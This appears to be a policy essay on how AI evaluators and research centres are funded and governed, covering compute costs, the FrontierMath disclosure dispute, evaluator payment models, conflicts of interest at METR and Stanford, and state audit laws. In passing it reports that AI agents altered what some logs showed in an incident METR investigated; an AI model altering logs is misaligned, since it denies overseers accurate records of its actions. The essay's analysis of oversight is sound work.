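Money also determines which experiments a centre can run. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied how computing power relates to success in publishing in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*. They used a keyword search to find 5,889 papers about foundation models among the 34,828 that eight leading AI conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. Adding papers rejected by or withdrawn from one conference brought the total to 6,517. They also surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers.

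The median accepted paper used four graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. A few projects used far more, which raised the mean to 46. Papers from institutions with more computing power tended to get more citations. The link was modest for the number of GPUs and stronger for the number of calculations they could do per second. Rejected papers used somewhat less computing power on average than accepted ones, but the two groups overlapped heavily.

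Hao and colleagues describe these correlations mostly in words and charts, without coefficients in the text, so it's hard to say how strong they are. The data are also thin, since only 16.5% of papers stated how many GPUs they used. Among 140 papers with both a published figure and a survey answer, 65 authors said they had used more GPUs than the paper stated, and 21 said fewer. Some hadn't counted experiments that were left out of the paper. GPT-4o mini, which extracted the figures, also missed many that human readers found.

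Even perfect data wouldn't show that more chips cause more citations. Suppose that famous and little-known laboratories publish equal numbers of papers. Papers from the famous laboratories average 60 citations and papers from the others average 20, however many chips they use. If 80% of the famous laboratories' papers use many chips, but only 20% of the others' do, then papers that use many chips average 52 citations and the rest average 28. The chips appear to nearly double the number of citations, even though they have no effect in this example.

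The study also can't count experiments that nobody ran because the chips cost too much. Only 13.3% of the papers focused on pre-training, the one stage that used significantly more GPUs than the others. Cost may keep researchers away from pre-training, or they may find other stages more interesting.

Only about 15% of papers named a type of funder. Of those, about 85% named a government, 29% a company and 10% a foundation (a paper can name several). Company researchers often have no outside grant to acknowledge, so these figures probably understate companies' share.

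#### What four chips can do

A common rule of thumb is that training a model takes six calculations multiplied by its number of parameters and its number of training tokens. Nvidia's A100, the GPU that Hao and colleagues found most often, can do about 1.25 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second at 40% of its top speed. Dividing the number of calculations by this speed gives rough times for several of the experiments on harmful capabilities and for Marin's first model.

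| Experiment | Calculations | Time on 4 A100s | Time on 1,000 A100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a *Deep Ignorance* model on 300 million tokens | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 7 hours | Not needed |
| Pre-training five *Deep Ignorance* models | 1.1 × 10²³ | 7 years | 11 days |
| Pre-training the 72 models in the poisoning study | 2.5 × 10²³ | 16 years | 23 days |
| Pre-training Marin's 8-billion-parameter model | 6.1 × 10²³ | 39 years | 56 days |

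A typical university group can therefore do the fine-tuning in a working day but can't realistically repeat the pre-training. The estimates leave out failed runs and testing time, and a model of this size may not run efficiently on four chips.

Public computing schemes are meant to fill this gap. *Ecosystem Requirements*, from the American government agency NTIA, notes that computing power is concentrated in the largest companies and some elite universities, and supports giving researchers more access to it. The United States began piloting its National AI Research Resource in January 2024. In 2025, Britain opened Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol with more than 5,000 Nvidia chips.

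A machine of that size could run any of the experiments in the table, but a project's allocation of computing time matters more than the machine's size. Repeating the *Deep Ignorance* pre-training would take about 250,000 A100-hours, so a scheme that gives many teams a few thousand hours each would support plenty of fine-tuning but no pre-training on this scale. Giving one team enough time for such an experiment would mean turning many others away.

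Public computers can't run closed models, so researchers who want to test one need API credits or money to buy access. Testing can be fairly cheap. For example, the median GPT-6.2 Astra run on AISI's hardest hacking range cost $168.

### Influence without censorship

Funders can affect what the public learns by choosing which topics to fund, even if they never alter a report. METR's donors, for example, pay for work on losing control of AI. They may get honest answers to every question they fund, but that work won't cover whether hiring software treats older applicants unfairly or how much data labellers earn.

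Researchers may also soften their work for fear of losing money or access. Newmoney reports that Kevin Werbach, who directs the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told CNBC that evaluators may worry about losing future work if their findings are negative. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship in which evaluators have no uniform rules to rely on. Refusing a company's money doesn't remove the pressure to soften findings if the evaluator still needs its cooperation. METR takes no payment, but it kept future invitations in mind when it edited its Hugging Face report.

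Selective publication can mislead readers even if every published result is correct. A company may publish favourable evaluations and keep the others private, or an evaluator may put off writing up an awkward result until the model is obsolete.

All of these are plausible, but a financial tie isn't evidence that any of them has happened. To show influence, researchers need evidence that the work would have been different without the tie. They might find a contract that restricts publication, compare drafts, or check whether funded researchers treat their funders more favourably than they treat other companies.

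Stanford's Transparency Index allows a crude version of the last test. Four of the 13 companies scored in 2025 (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) are on the centre's list of supporters and donors of credits. They averaged 47 points, compared with about 38 for the other nine. But the two highest scorers, IBM and Writer, aren't on the list, and OpenAI scored below the overall average. With so few companies and scores ranging from 14 to 95, a gap of nine points could easily be chance. Companies willing to help academics may also be more open in general. The comparison isn't good evidence of favouritism, but it's too small to rule it out.

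### OpenAI and FrontierMath

In the dispute over FrontierMath, a contract did change what an evaluator told people. Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, announced this benchmark of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems in November 2024. Epoch didn't disclose that OpenAI had paid for it until 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions.

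Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted in January 2025 that Epoch had made a mistake. He said the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was holding back a separate set to check results independently.

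The contract delayed the disclosure, which is direct evidence that OpenAI's funding influenced what Epoch said about the benchmark. There is no comparable evidence that it influenced the scores. When Epoch tested the publicly released o3 in April 2025, it published a score of about 10%, lower than the one OpenAI had reported. The gap doesn't prove that OpenAI had trained on the problems, because the two tests used different versions of the model, different amounts of computing power and partly different problems. But OpenAI's access gave it an opportunity to train on them that its rivals didn't have, and outsiders had to trust an unwritten promise that it wouldn't.

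Epoch is now much more open about such ties. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists OpenAI as a partner on the development of FrontierMath in 2024/25, and on an audit of its data and a tool for checking answers to a related set of open problems in 2026. Epoch promises to disclose industry sponsorship and agreements on access to data, and says that before accepting a project it asks whether it will have full editorial independence. It has also worked for Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. Having several rival clients gives it less reason to favour any one of them, though it may still want to stay on good terms with the industry.

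Epoch publishes amounts for nearly all its large donations but not for its company contracts, so readers can't work out how much it depends on OpenAI. About 96% of the donated money for which Epoch gives an amount comes from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. Coefficient Giving has given about $47.8 million since June 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026.

Epoch also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. It says gains would let it do more when its work matters most. The shares are part of a diversified portfolio, but they give an organisation that measures AI progress a small stake in the industry's success.

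### Four ways to pay an evaluator

Payment arrangements differ in who bears the cost and, more importantly, in who chooses the evaluator.

| Source of money | Who chooses the evaluator | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | Anthropic and Accenture | The evaluator wants to be hired again |
| Philanthropy | Donors choose whom to fund, and developers choose whom to admit | METR | Donors' interests determine the topics |
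| Taxation | The government | UK AI Security Institute | Politicians can cut the budget or interfere |
| A compulsory pooled fund | An independent administrator | None yet | It needs a law and new institutions |

#### The developer pays

Developers can afford to fund the research, and work can start quickly when they do. Anthropic is paying Faculty, the AI unit of the consultancy Accenture, to examine its safeguards and the behaviour of its models. According to Newmoney, Anthropic considers the work urgent but would prefer pooled or government funding in the long run. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one evaluation contract, but it may hope to sell Anthropic other services.

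Kalkar and colleagues would forbid evaluators to sell advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate, a restriction similar to those American law has placed on financial auditors since 2002. They would also stop developers from choosing their evaluators, because of the problems with credit ratings before the financial crisis of 2008. Banks paid rating agencies to assess the securities they were selling, and if one agency refused to give a security the top rating, AAA, the bank could go to another. Many securities backed by risky mortgages were rated AAA. Investors relied on the ratings, and the securities lost their value when the housing market collapsed.

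A developer that shops around for evaluators can mislead people even if every evaluator is honest. If a model has a serious fault and each evaluator independently has an 80% chance of finding it, a developer that hires one evaluator has a 20% chance of getting a clean report. A developer that hires four has a 59% chance (1 − 0.8⁴) of getting at least one clean report, and can publish only that one. Requiring developers to publish every report they commission would remove this advantage, but evaluators would still have a reason to be lenient if they wanted to be hired again.

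Pressure from customers and insurers might make the developer-pays model work better. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy chief who now runs a non-profit promoting AI audits, suggests in Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) that business customers could demand audits before buying a model, and that insurers could require them before providing cover. An insurer loses money when it underestimates a risk, so it has reason to want a strict evaluator. But it will mainly care about losses it has to pay for, and many people harmed by AI have no claim on the developer's insurance. Investors before the 2008 financial crisis also had money at stake, but still relied on bad credit ratings.

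#### Philanthropy

Donations have allowed METR and Epoch to do research that few customers would have bought, and to publish it for free. Sarma and colleagues urge philanthropists and governments to expand such independent testing. They name RAND, their own publisher, among the organisations doing it.

However, a donor can lose interest, and an organisation that relies on one donor has little protection against this. Donors also can't make a developer cooperate.

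#### Taxation

A government can run its own testing institute or fund other people's work. Britain does both through the AI Security Institute, which also supports METR. Tax money lets evaluators study harms when neither customers nor donors want to pay for the research. A legislature can also give a state body legal powers.

This model is politically vulnerable because governments set institutes' budgets and sometimes keep them silent, as the American centre's recent history suggests. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have also made American agencies less independent and weakened the role of their expertise. It therefore proposes that private auditors do the testing under government oversight.

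Kalkar and colleagues object that taxpayers shouldn't have to pay to check a profitable company's products. Companies know more than anyone else about the risks they create, but may spend too little on understanding or reducing them. Making companies pay for verification puts the cost on the people who profit from the product.

#### A compulsory pooled fund

With a pooled fund, developers pay for evaluations but don't choose who does them. In Kalkar and colleagues' version, a law would require developers to pay a sliding-scale fee in advance. A separate body would decide which evaluators were qualified. An administrator with no company representatives on its board would then invite bids for each evaluation, and a committee whose members serve fixed terms would compare the bids on technical quality and security before looking at price. A developer could object to an evaluator that had a conflict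 of interest or lacked a qualification, but it couldn't pick a replacement.

The fund would pay evaluators for completing agreed stages of work. They would get no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more faults, since either would give them a reason to slant the findings. Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeating evaluations and investigating incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block that work.

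The Federation of American Scientists proposes a similar scheme, in which a federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors and assign them to audits, but the industry fee would be opt-in. An opt-in fee would be easier to introduce because companies that disliked it could stay out, but those might be the companies that most need an audit.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* recommends that an independent non-profit run the funding pool, partly because competitors that share money and plans might breach antitrust law. It cites the AI Safety Fund, which the non-profit Meridian Institute initially managed.

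None of the precedents Kalkar and colleagues cite is quite the same as their proposal. America's Public Company Accounting Oversight Board collects compulsory fees from companies, but uses them to supervise auditors that the companies still choose. Drug companies have paid fees towards government reviews of their products since 1992, but government staff do the reviews. The closest precedent is probably Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which can appoint an outside expert to review a financial firm and make the firm pay.

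Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about the company's content decisions, shows why Kalkar and colleagues want funding to be compulsory. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to cover the board's first six years, but after that the board needs further payments from Meta to survive.

#### Cost, delay and capture

The cost looks manageable for the biggest developers. A fund the size of the UK institute's budget, roughly $80 million a year, would cost the six companies that signed the White House's voluntary accord about $13 million each if they split it equally. That is small compared with the cost of developing a leading system. A flat fee of that size would ruin a small developer, which is why the sliding scale matters. The fund would also need more money if it covered the many businesses that build products on these models, as Kalkar and colleagues eventually want.

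Delay is a more serious problem. Kalkar and colleagues report that leading laboratories release a new model about every two months on average. If inviting bids, choosing an evaluator and hearing objections took six weeks, little time would remain for testing before release. The proposal allows the administrator to save time by assigning evaluators in rotation from an approved list, but disputes over access would still cause delays. A developer could benefit from prolonging these disputes unless the law made it wait for the evaluation before releasing the model.

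A pooled fund could also be captured, meaning that the industry could gain control of the body meant to check it. Few people can evaluate frontier models, and many of them have worked for the developers or have friends there. Kalkar and colleagues propose declarations of interest, yearly audits and a ban on companies voting on awards. These measures should help, but developers could still lobby politicians over the size of the fee and the rules for qualifying. Evaluators would also have to please the fund's administrator, because if it assigned all the work, it could ruin an evaluator that criticised it.

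A pool can't be compulsory without legislation, and no American law makes one compulsory. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets organisations qualify as independent verifiers of AI, but it doesn't require any developer to use one.

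## Who governs the centres and checks their independence

Funders influence a centre's research on foundation models, but so do the people who appoint its director, decide what it studies, and can hold back a report or shut the centre down. Who holds these powers usually differs between university centres, non-profits and company teams.

| Power | Stanford's CRFM | METR | Anthropic's Frontier Red Team |
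|---|---|---|---|
| Appoint the leader | The university and its institute HAI | The board of directors | Company management |
| Set the agenda | Mostly the professors | METR's leaders, within the access that developers allow | Company management |
| Stop a publication | Hardly anyone, since professors don't need permission to publish | METR's leaders, and sometimes a developer under a contract | Company management |
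| Close the group | The university | The board | Company management |

The table shows how American universities, non-profits and companies normally work, and a particular contract or set of bylaws may differ.

Non-profits such as METR have no owners. Their directors hire and fire the chief executive, approve the budget, can dissolve the organisation and often choose their own successors. A state attorney general can step in if directors misuse charitable money, but not because a report was too favourable to a developer. Donors and developers can't formally close METR, though it would struggle without donations or access to models.

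METR also limits what its own staff know. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed", which cover access to unreleased models, relationships with developers, policy work and funding. These limits make leaks less likely, but an employee may not know enough about a colleague's project to notice a conflict of interest.

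In a company, management holds all four powers. In May 2024, OpenAI broke up its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling very capable AI, less than a year after creating it and just after both of the team's leaders had left. Google fired Timnit Gebru after a dispute over publishing a paper. Anthropic has an unusual safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can elect most of its directors. But the trust doesn't run the red team or approve its papers.

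### Stanford's centre and its director

CRFM's professors have much more freedom than company researchers. They can choose their own subjects, and Stanford's policy on openness in research generally prevents outside sponsors from vetoing publication. HAI and the university have little power over any one paper, but they have a great deal of power over whether a group survives because they control jobs, space and the use of Stanford's name.

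The Transparency Index also has outside advisers. Stanford HAI's *CRFM Names Advisory Board for the Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) names five: the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, the legal scholar Daniel Ho, the philosopher Danielle Allen, the economist Daron Acemoglu, and Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence and chaired the board. Only Ho was at Stanford, where he was also a senior fellow at HAI.

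The board's job was to meet the index team regularly and advise on how to measure transparency, compute the scores and present them. Such advisers can catch a badly written indicator, and they can resign in public if the team ignores them. But the announcement gave the board no power to block a score or replace the team's leaders, and CRFM had chosen its members.

CRFM's director, Liang, has business interests in the field he studies. The biography for his April 2026 talk on Marin describes him as a co-founder of Together AI and Simile AI. Together rents out computing power and runs open-weight models for customers. CRFM thanks Together for donating computing power, but HAI's profile of Liang, which gives his university posts and awards, mentions neither company.

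Together isn't one of the 13 companies scored in the 2025 Transparency Index, so Liang's conflict of interest as CRFM's director is indirect. Together's business grows when more people want to use open-weight models, and CRFM compares these models with closed ones, awards a point for releasing weights and builds open models of its own. A decision that favoured openness could therefore help Together, even if the centre made it for scientific reasons. Liang supported open research well before he helped to start the company, and there is no evidence that his stake has changed any result. Sceptics can also check HELM's scores against its published prompts and answers.

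Stanford's conflict-of-interest policy requires professors to report every year any outside interests related to their university work, and normally limits consulting to 13 days a quarter. If the university sees a conflict, it can require a remedy, such as disclosure in papers or oversight by someone without a stake. The reports go to the university, not the public, so outsiders generally can't tell what it decided in a particular case. CRFM could easily give readers most of the information they need by adding a line about Together to its list of supporters.

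### The end of the Stanford Internet Observatory

Academic freedom doesn't protect everyone at a university equally. The Stanford Internet Observatory, which found the abuse images in the LAION-5B dataset, depended on grants and employed researchers on limited contracts.

The Stanford Internet Observatory opened in 2019 under Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief. Besides its work on child safety, it studied false claims about the 2020 election and COVID-19 vaccines, and it reported some posts containing them to social media companies. Republican politicians accused it of helping the government censor conservatives. In 2023 the House Judiciary Committee, led by Jim Jordan, subpoenaed Stanford, and conservative activists sued the university and some of its researchers.

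Stamos stepped down as director that November. In June 2024 the newsletter Platformer reported that Stanford was winding down the Observatory. The university had not renewed the contract of Renée DiResta, the Observatory's research manager, and other staff had been told to look for new jobs.

One explanation for the changes at Stanford's Observatory was the cost of the lawsuits and the congressional inquiry, which Platformer put at millions of dollars. DiResta and others from the group blamed a political campaign against their research. Stanford denied that it had dismantled the Observatory because of outside pressure, and said the founding grants were about to run out. It also said the child safety work would continue under new leadership.

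All three can be true. A group that attracts subpoenas is expensive to defend, and donors may avoid it for the same reason the university does. Stanford kept the child safety work but ended the election work, which had drawn the attacks. A shortage of money doesn't by itself explain that choice, though grants for child safety may have been easier to find. Politics therefore probably mattered, but only the university's internal records could show whether it would have found the money if nobody had sued.

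Letting contracts expire was enough to end the election research, without censoring any report. Junior researchers at any university that relies on short grants face the same risk if they study companies or governments with powerful allies. A tenured professor like Liang is much safer, although his staff may not be.

### The case against the evaluators

In its open letter on embedding, the AI Evaluator Forum said that AI companies should use evaluators that are "meaningfully independent". Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, replied that many of the Forum's twelve members don't meet that description. He published a map of their ties to AI companies and to effective altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and its donors have funded much of the research on catastrophic AI risk.

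He describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities support organisations that call themselves independent evaluators, and staff move between all of these. One of his examples is Page Hedley, who runs the organisation Guidelight. Hedley was previously a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI, a research fellow at a Georgetown University centre that effective altruist donors support, and AI programme director at Longview Philanthropy. Another example is Rajiv Dattani, a board member and former chief operating officer of METR, who was also a founding adviser to Transluce.

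METR can refuse Anthropic's money and still accept donations from people who would gain if Anthropic became more valuable. Anthropic has named Eric Schmidt among its investors in 2021 and the trading firm Jane Street among those in 2025. Schmidt's family philanthropy supports METR, and so do people from Jane Street.

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), published by Axios that September, reported more personal ties. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. (METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded.) An Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR. Curi writes that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety groups too close to the leading companies.

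Bak-Coleman asks readers to imagine that the companies were BP and Shell, the charity "Carboniferous Giving" and the evaluator "Cleaner Futures". Most people would be suspicious, even after learning that a charity had passed the money on. He also cites tobacco and drug research. The drug comparison is weaker than it looks, because the evidence is mainly about studies that manufacturers sponsor directly, an arrangement METR refuses.

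He doesn't identify any finding that an evaluator changed because of these ties. He also says he relied heavily on AI to make the map, and he invites corrections. He argues that legitimacy depends on whether the public can trust the structure, whatever the people in it intend.

#### The replies

METR defends its independence mainly by saying that it takes no money from frontier developers. Taking no such money removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but it doesn't address the complaint about donors, marriages and former jobs.

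A METR spokesperson also told Axios that Christiano joined the OpenAI board after the investigation had ended. This is a reasonable answer for the August report, unless he and OpenAI were already discussing the post during the investigation. It doesn't address later work, because Christiano was already on the foundation's board in November, when METR agreed to examine one of OpenAI's training runs. METR could address this by keeping the investigator off OpenAI projects.

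AI companies and safety officials told Axios that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the leading laboratories are well suited to evaluating models. They have a point, because someone who has trained a frontier model knows where to look for problems, and very few people outside a handful of companies have trained one. A rule against hiring anyone with past ties to those companies would leave evaluators less skilled and might make them easier to mislead.

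The field's small size explains these ties, but they can still do harm. Kalkar and colleagues cite research that found "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and company staff, who often share ideas about which risks matter, and they worry that people who think alike will miss the same things. The field is so small that their own team of four includes Chowdhury, who chaired the Transparency Index's advisory board.

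The alternatives that Curi describes also have conflicts of interest. Booz Allen, a large government contractor, evaluates AI systems for clients and presumably wants to keep those clients. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese laboratories review each other's models, but a developer has an interest in finding fault with its rivals and in learning how their models work.

Critics fear different biases. An evaluator who has friends at a developer or owns shares in it might go easy on its models, while one who joined the field out of fear that AI will kill everyone might exaggerate the danger. Many effective altruists who work on AI worry about catastrophe, so their beliefs could lead them to overstate a model's danger while their friendships with developers' staff lead them to understate it. These biases don't reliably cancel out, because they may affect different questions.

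### Applying METR's own test

METR's conflict-of-interest policy, as quoted by Bak-Coleman, includes a test for such cases. METR first writes down the full details of any potential conflict among the staff working on a risk assessment, and how those people contributed. It then asks whether a reasonable outsider who read this would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

It's a good test because it depends on what people did as well as whom they know. An evaluator's marriage to a board member matters a lot if the evaluator wrote the conclusions but very little if they only fixed the charts.

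The person with the tie was a lead investigator on the Hugging Face report, so a reasonable reader would want to know about it. If OpenAI first approached Christiano after the report was finished, I doubt that many readers would trust the findings much less. METR also contradicted OpenAI on an awkward point by finding that agents had altered what some logs showed, which is some evidence against favouritism. If the discussions had begun before the report was finished, many readers probably would trust the findings much less, even if nobody had changed a word.

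The former Anthropic employee's case depends mostly on whether they still have a financial stake in the company. Someone who still held Anthropic shares and assessed Anthropic would clearly fail the test. They would also have a conflict of interest in assessing OpenAI, because bad news about a rival could make their shares more valuable. Someone who had sold the shares and assessed neither company would probably pass.

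METR's donors are harder to judge because METR doesn't publish the amounts they give. Most readers wouldn't mind if a donor with a stake in Anthropic gave a small unrestricted gift and had no say over the work, but they might if that donor supplied a third of the budget.

The test's weakness is that METR applies it to itself. Staff have to imagine publishing the details, and people who believe in their own honesty are likely to imagine a sympathetic reader. METR could ask somebody outside the field to decide, or publish a statement of interests with each assessment, as medical journals require of authors.

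A fixed rule is easier to check but catches fewer conflicts of interest. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a rule that bars evaluators from assessing a company if they or an immediate family member directly hold its shares. It would not exclude an evaluator married to one of the company's directors if neither of them held shares.

#### Checking the work instead of the people

Kalkar and colleagues also borrow an idea from forensic science, where laboratories sometimes slip test samples into ordinary casework to see whether analysts get them right. A body that oversees evaluators could likewise plant known faults in models and count how many each evaluator reports.

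Suppose an evaluator normally finds 80% of planted faults. If ten are planted in the models of a company it has ties to, it should find about eight. If it worked as well as usual, it would have only about a 3% chance of finding five or fewer. If its ties had cut its success rate to 50%, that chance would be 62%. A poor result might instead mean that these ten faults were harder to find, so the testers would need to plant similar faults in other companies' models for comparison. They would also need the developers' cooperation. No such scheme exists for AI evaluators yet.

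### Which laws require an audit

Several American states have begun to write rules for AI auditors, although only Illinois requires developers to hire one.

| Measure | Who must have an audit | Who chooses or approves the auditor | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, every year | The developer | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, if later |
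| California SB 813 | Nobody | The Government Operations Agency designates verifiers | The agency must set its criteria by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody | Auditors must register with the same agency | 1 January 2029 |
| Connecticut's pilot | Nobody | The Department of Consumer Protection approves up to five verifiers | 1 October 2027 to 31 March 2031 |
| White House accord | The six companies that signed, by their own promise | Presumably the companies | Signed on 29 September 2026 |

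#### Illinois

The Illinois law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that the corresponding laws in California and New York require developers to disclose how they manage risks but do not require audits.

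Under the Illinois bill, the developer picks and pays the auditor. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) describes the bill's safeguards. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer apart from its fee, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must let the auditor see reasonably necessary material without redactions. The audit report must name the people involved and explain how the auditor handled their conflicts of interest, whereas under METR's test, staff are only asked to consider such conflicts.

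The auditor checks whether the developer has obeyed the law, including the requirement to follow its own published plan for managing catastrophic risks. The auditor doesn't have to test the model. Since the developer writes the plan and chooses the thresholds at which a capability counts as dangerous, a developer with a weak plan could pass the audit by following it. An audit could still catch a developer that promised tests and then skipped them.

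Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The penalty for failing to get an audit is up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. $3 million is 0.6% of yearly revenue for the smallest company covered and trivial for the largest. The embarrassment of missing a legally required audit may be a bigger deterrent.

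In *Testimony opposing Illinois SB 315* (2026), the technology trade association NetChoice calls the audit requirement "an impossible compliance obligation on an unrealistic timeline", arguing that the auditing profession it relies on doesn't exist. NetChoice has an interest in avoiding regulation, but Kalkar and colleagues, who want more verification, agree that nobody yet has the criteria or institutions to certify AI evaluators. Illinois's audits begin on the day that California's criteria are due and a year before California's register takes effect, so the first auditors may have no official qualification.

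I think the audits are still possible. Few developers are big enough to need one, and accountants and consultants already know how to check whether a company follows its own procedures. But there is a shortage of people who can do this and also understand frontier models.

#### California and Connecticut

California's two laws regulate the auditors. Under SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), an organisation can apply to become a designated "independent verification organization". It may accept a normal market fee from the company it assesses if the fee doesn't depend on the result. Every year, it must report any changes in its funding that bear on its independence. The agency can set up procedures to suspend a verifier for conflicts of interest, misleading reports or poor security. Working groups that advise on the standards must include engineers from competing AI companies, who know the subject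 but may prefer standards that their employers can easily meet.

From 2029, AB 1405 will ban unregistered people from selling or conducting certain AI audits. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reports that registered auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company they are auditing, or audit a company if they have a relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Legislators removed a stricter rule that would have barred auditors from joining a company within 12 months of auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. Without that rule, a registered auditor who has just left Anthropic could audit it, unless the old job would reasonably be expected to impair their independence.

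Neither law requires developers to buy an audit, so they need another reason to want one. An early version of SB 813 offered them protection in court. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the developer of a certified model would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care unless an injured person proved otherwise. That would have made a lenient verifier very valuable to developers. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

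Connecticut also offers verified companies help in court, within tighter limits. According to a legislative analysis from the Connecticut General Assembly (2026), a company may use its verification as evidence when sued over an injury or property damage, if the verifier had checked for that type of harm. It can't do so if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make a required correction. Verification doesn't help a company against the state's attorney general.

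Applicants to Connecticut's scheme propose their own definition of acceptable risk and how to measure it. This suits a young field with no agreed tests, but a verifier could attract customers by proposing a low standard, and the state's officials would need enough expertise to notice. The department can withdraw a verifier's approval if a verified model causes the harm the programme was meant to prevent because the verifier's methods were seriously flawed. The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 15 months after it starts, which may be too soon to learn much about rare harms.

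#### The White House accord

President Trump signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord, but no court can enforce it.

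The accord applies to some of the most important developers more than a year before the first Illinois audits. Its weakness is that a company can hire an auditor it likes or leave the accord. Kalkar and colleagues see it as an endorsement of self-regulation and worry that it will make independent verification less meaningful. A stricter proposal, the FRONTIER AI Act, was introduced in Congress in July 2026 and would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months by verifiers licensed through the Commerce Department.

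#### Research that falls outside the rules

California's SB 813 defines a covered audit as an assessment, done on behalf of somebody else, of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Most of the work that research centres do doesn't meet this definition. A university that scores companies' transparency on its own initiative probably falls outside it, as does a non-profit that measures how long a model can work without help. But universities and non-profits can be auditors under the definition, so METR might have to register if it checked a developer's compliance for Illinois and California at the same time.

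Leaving ordinary research unregulated protects researchers, because a state that could license them could also silence them. Politicians without that power still caused trouble for the Observatory's staff. But the lack of regulation also means that nobody outside Stanford or METR has a legal duty to check the conflicts of interest described here. Readers have to rely on what the centres disclose and on critics who look up where staff used to work.
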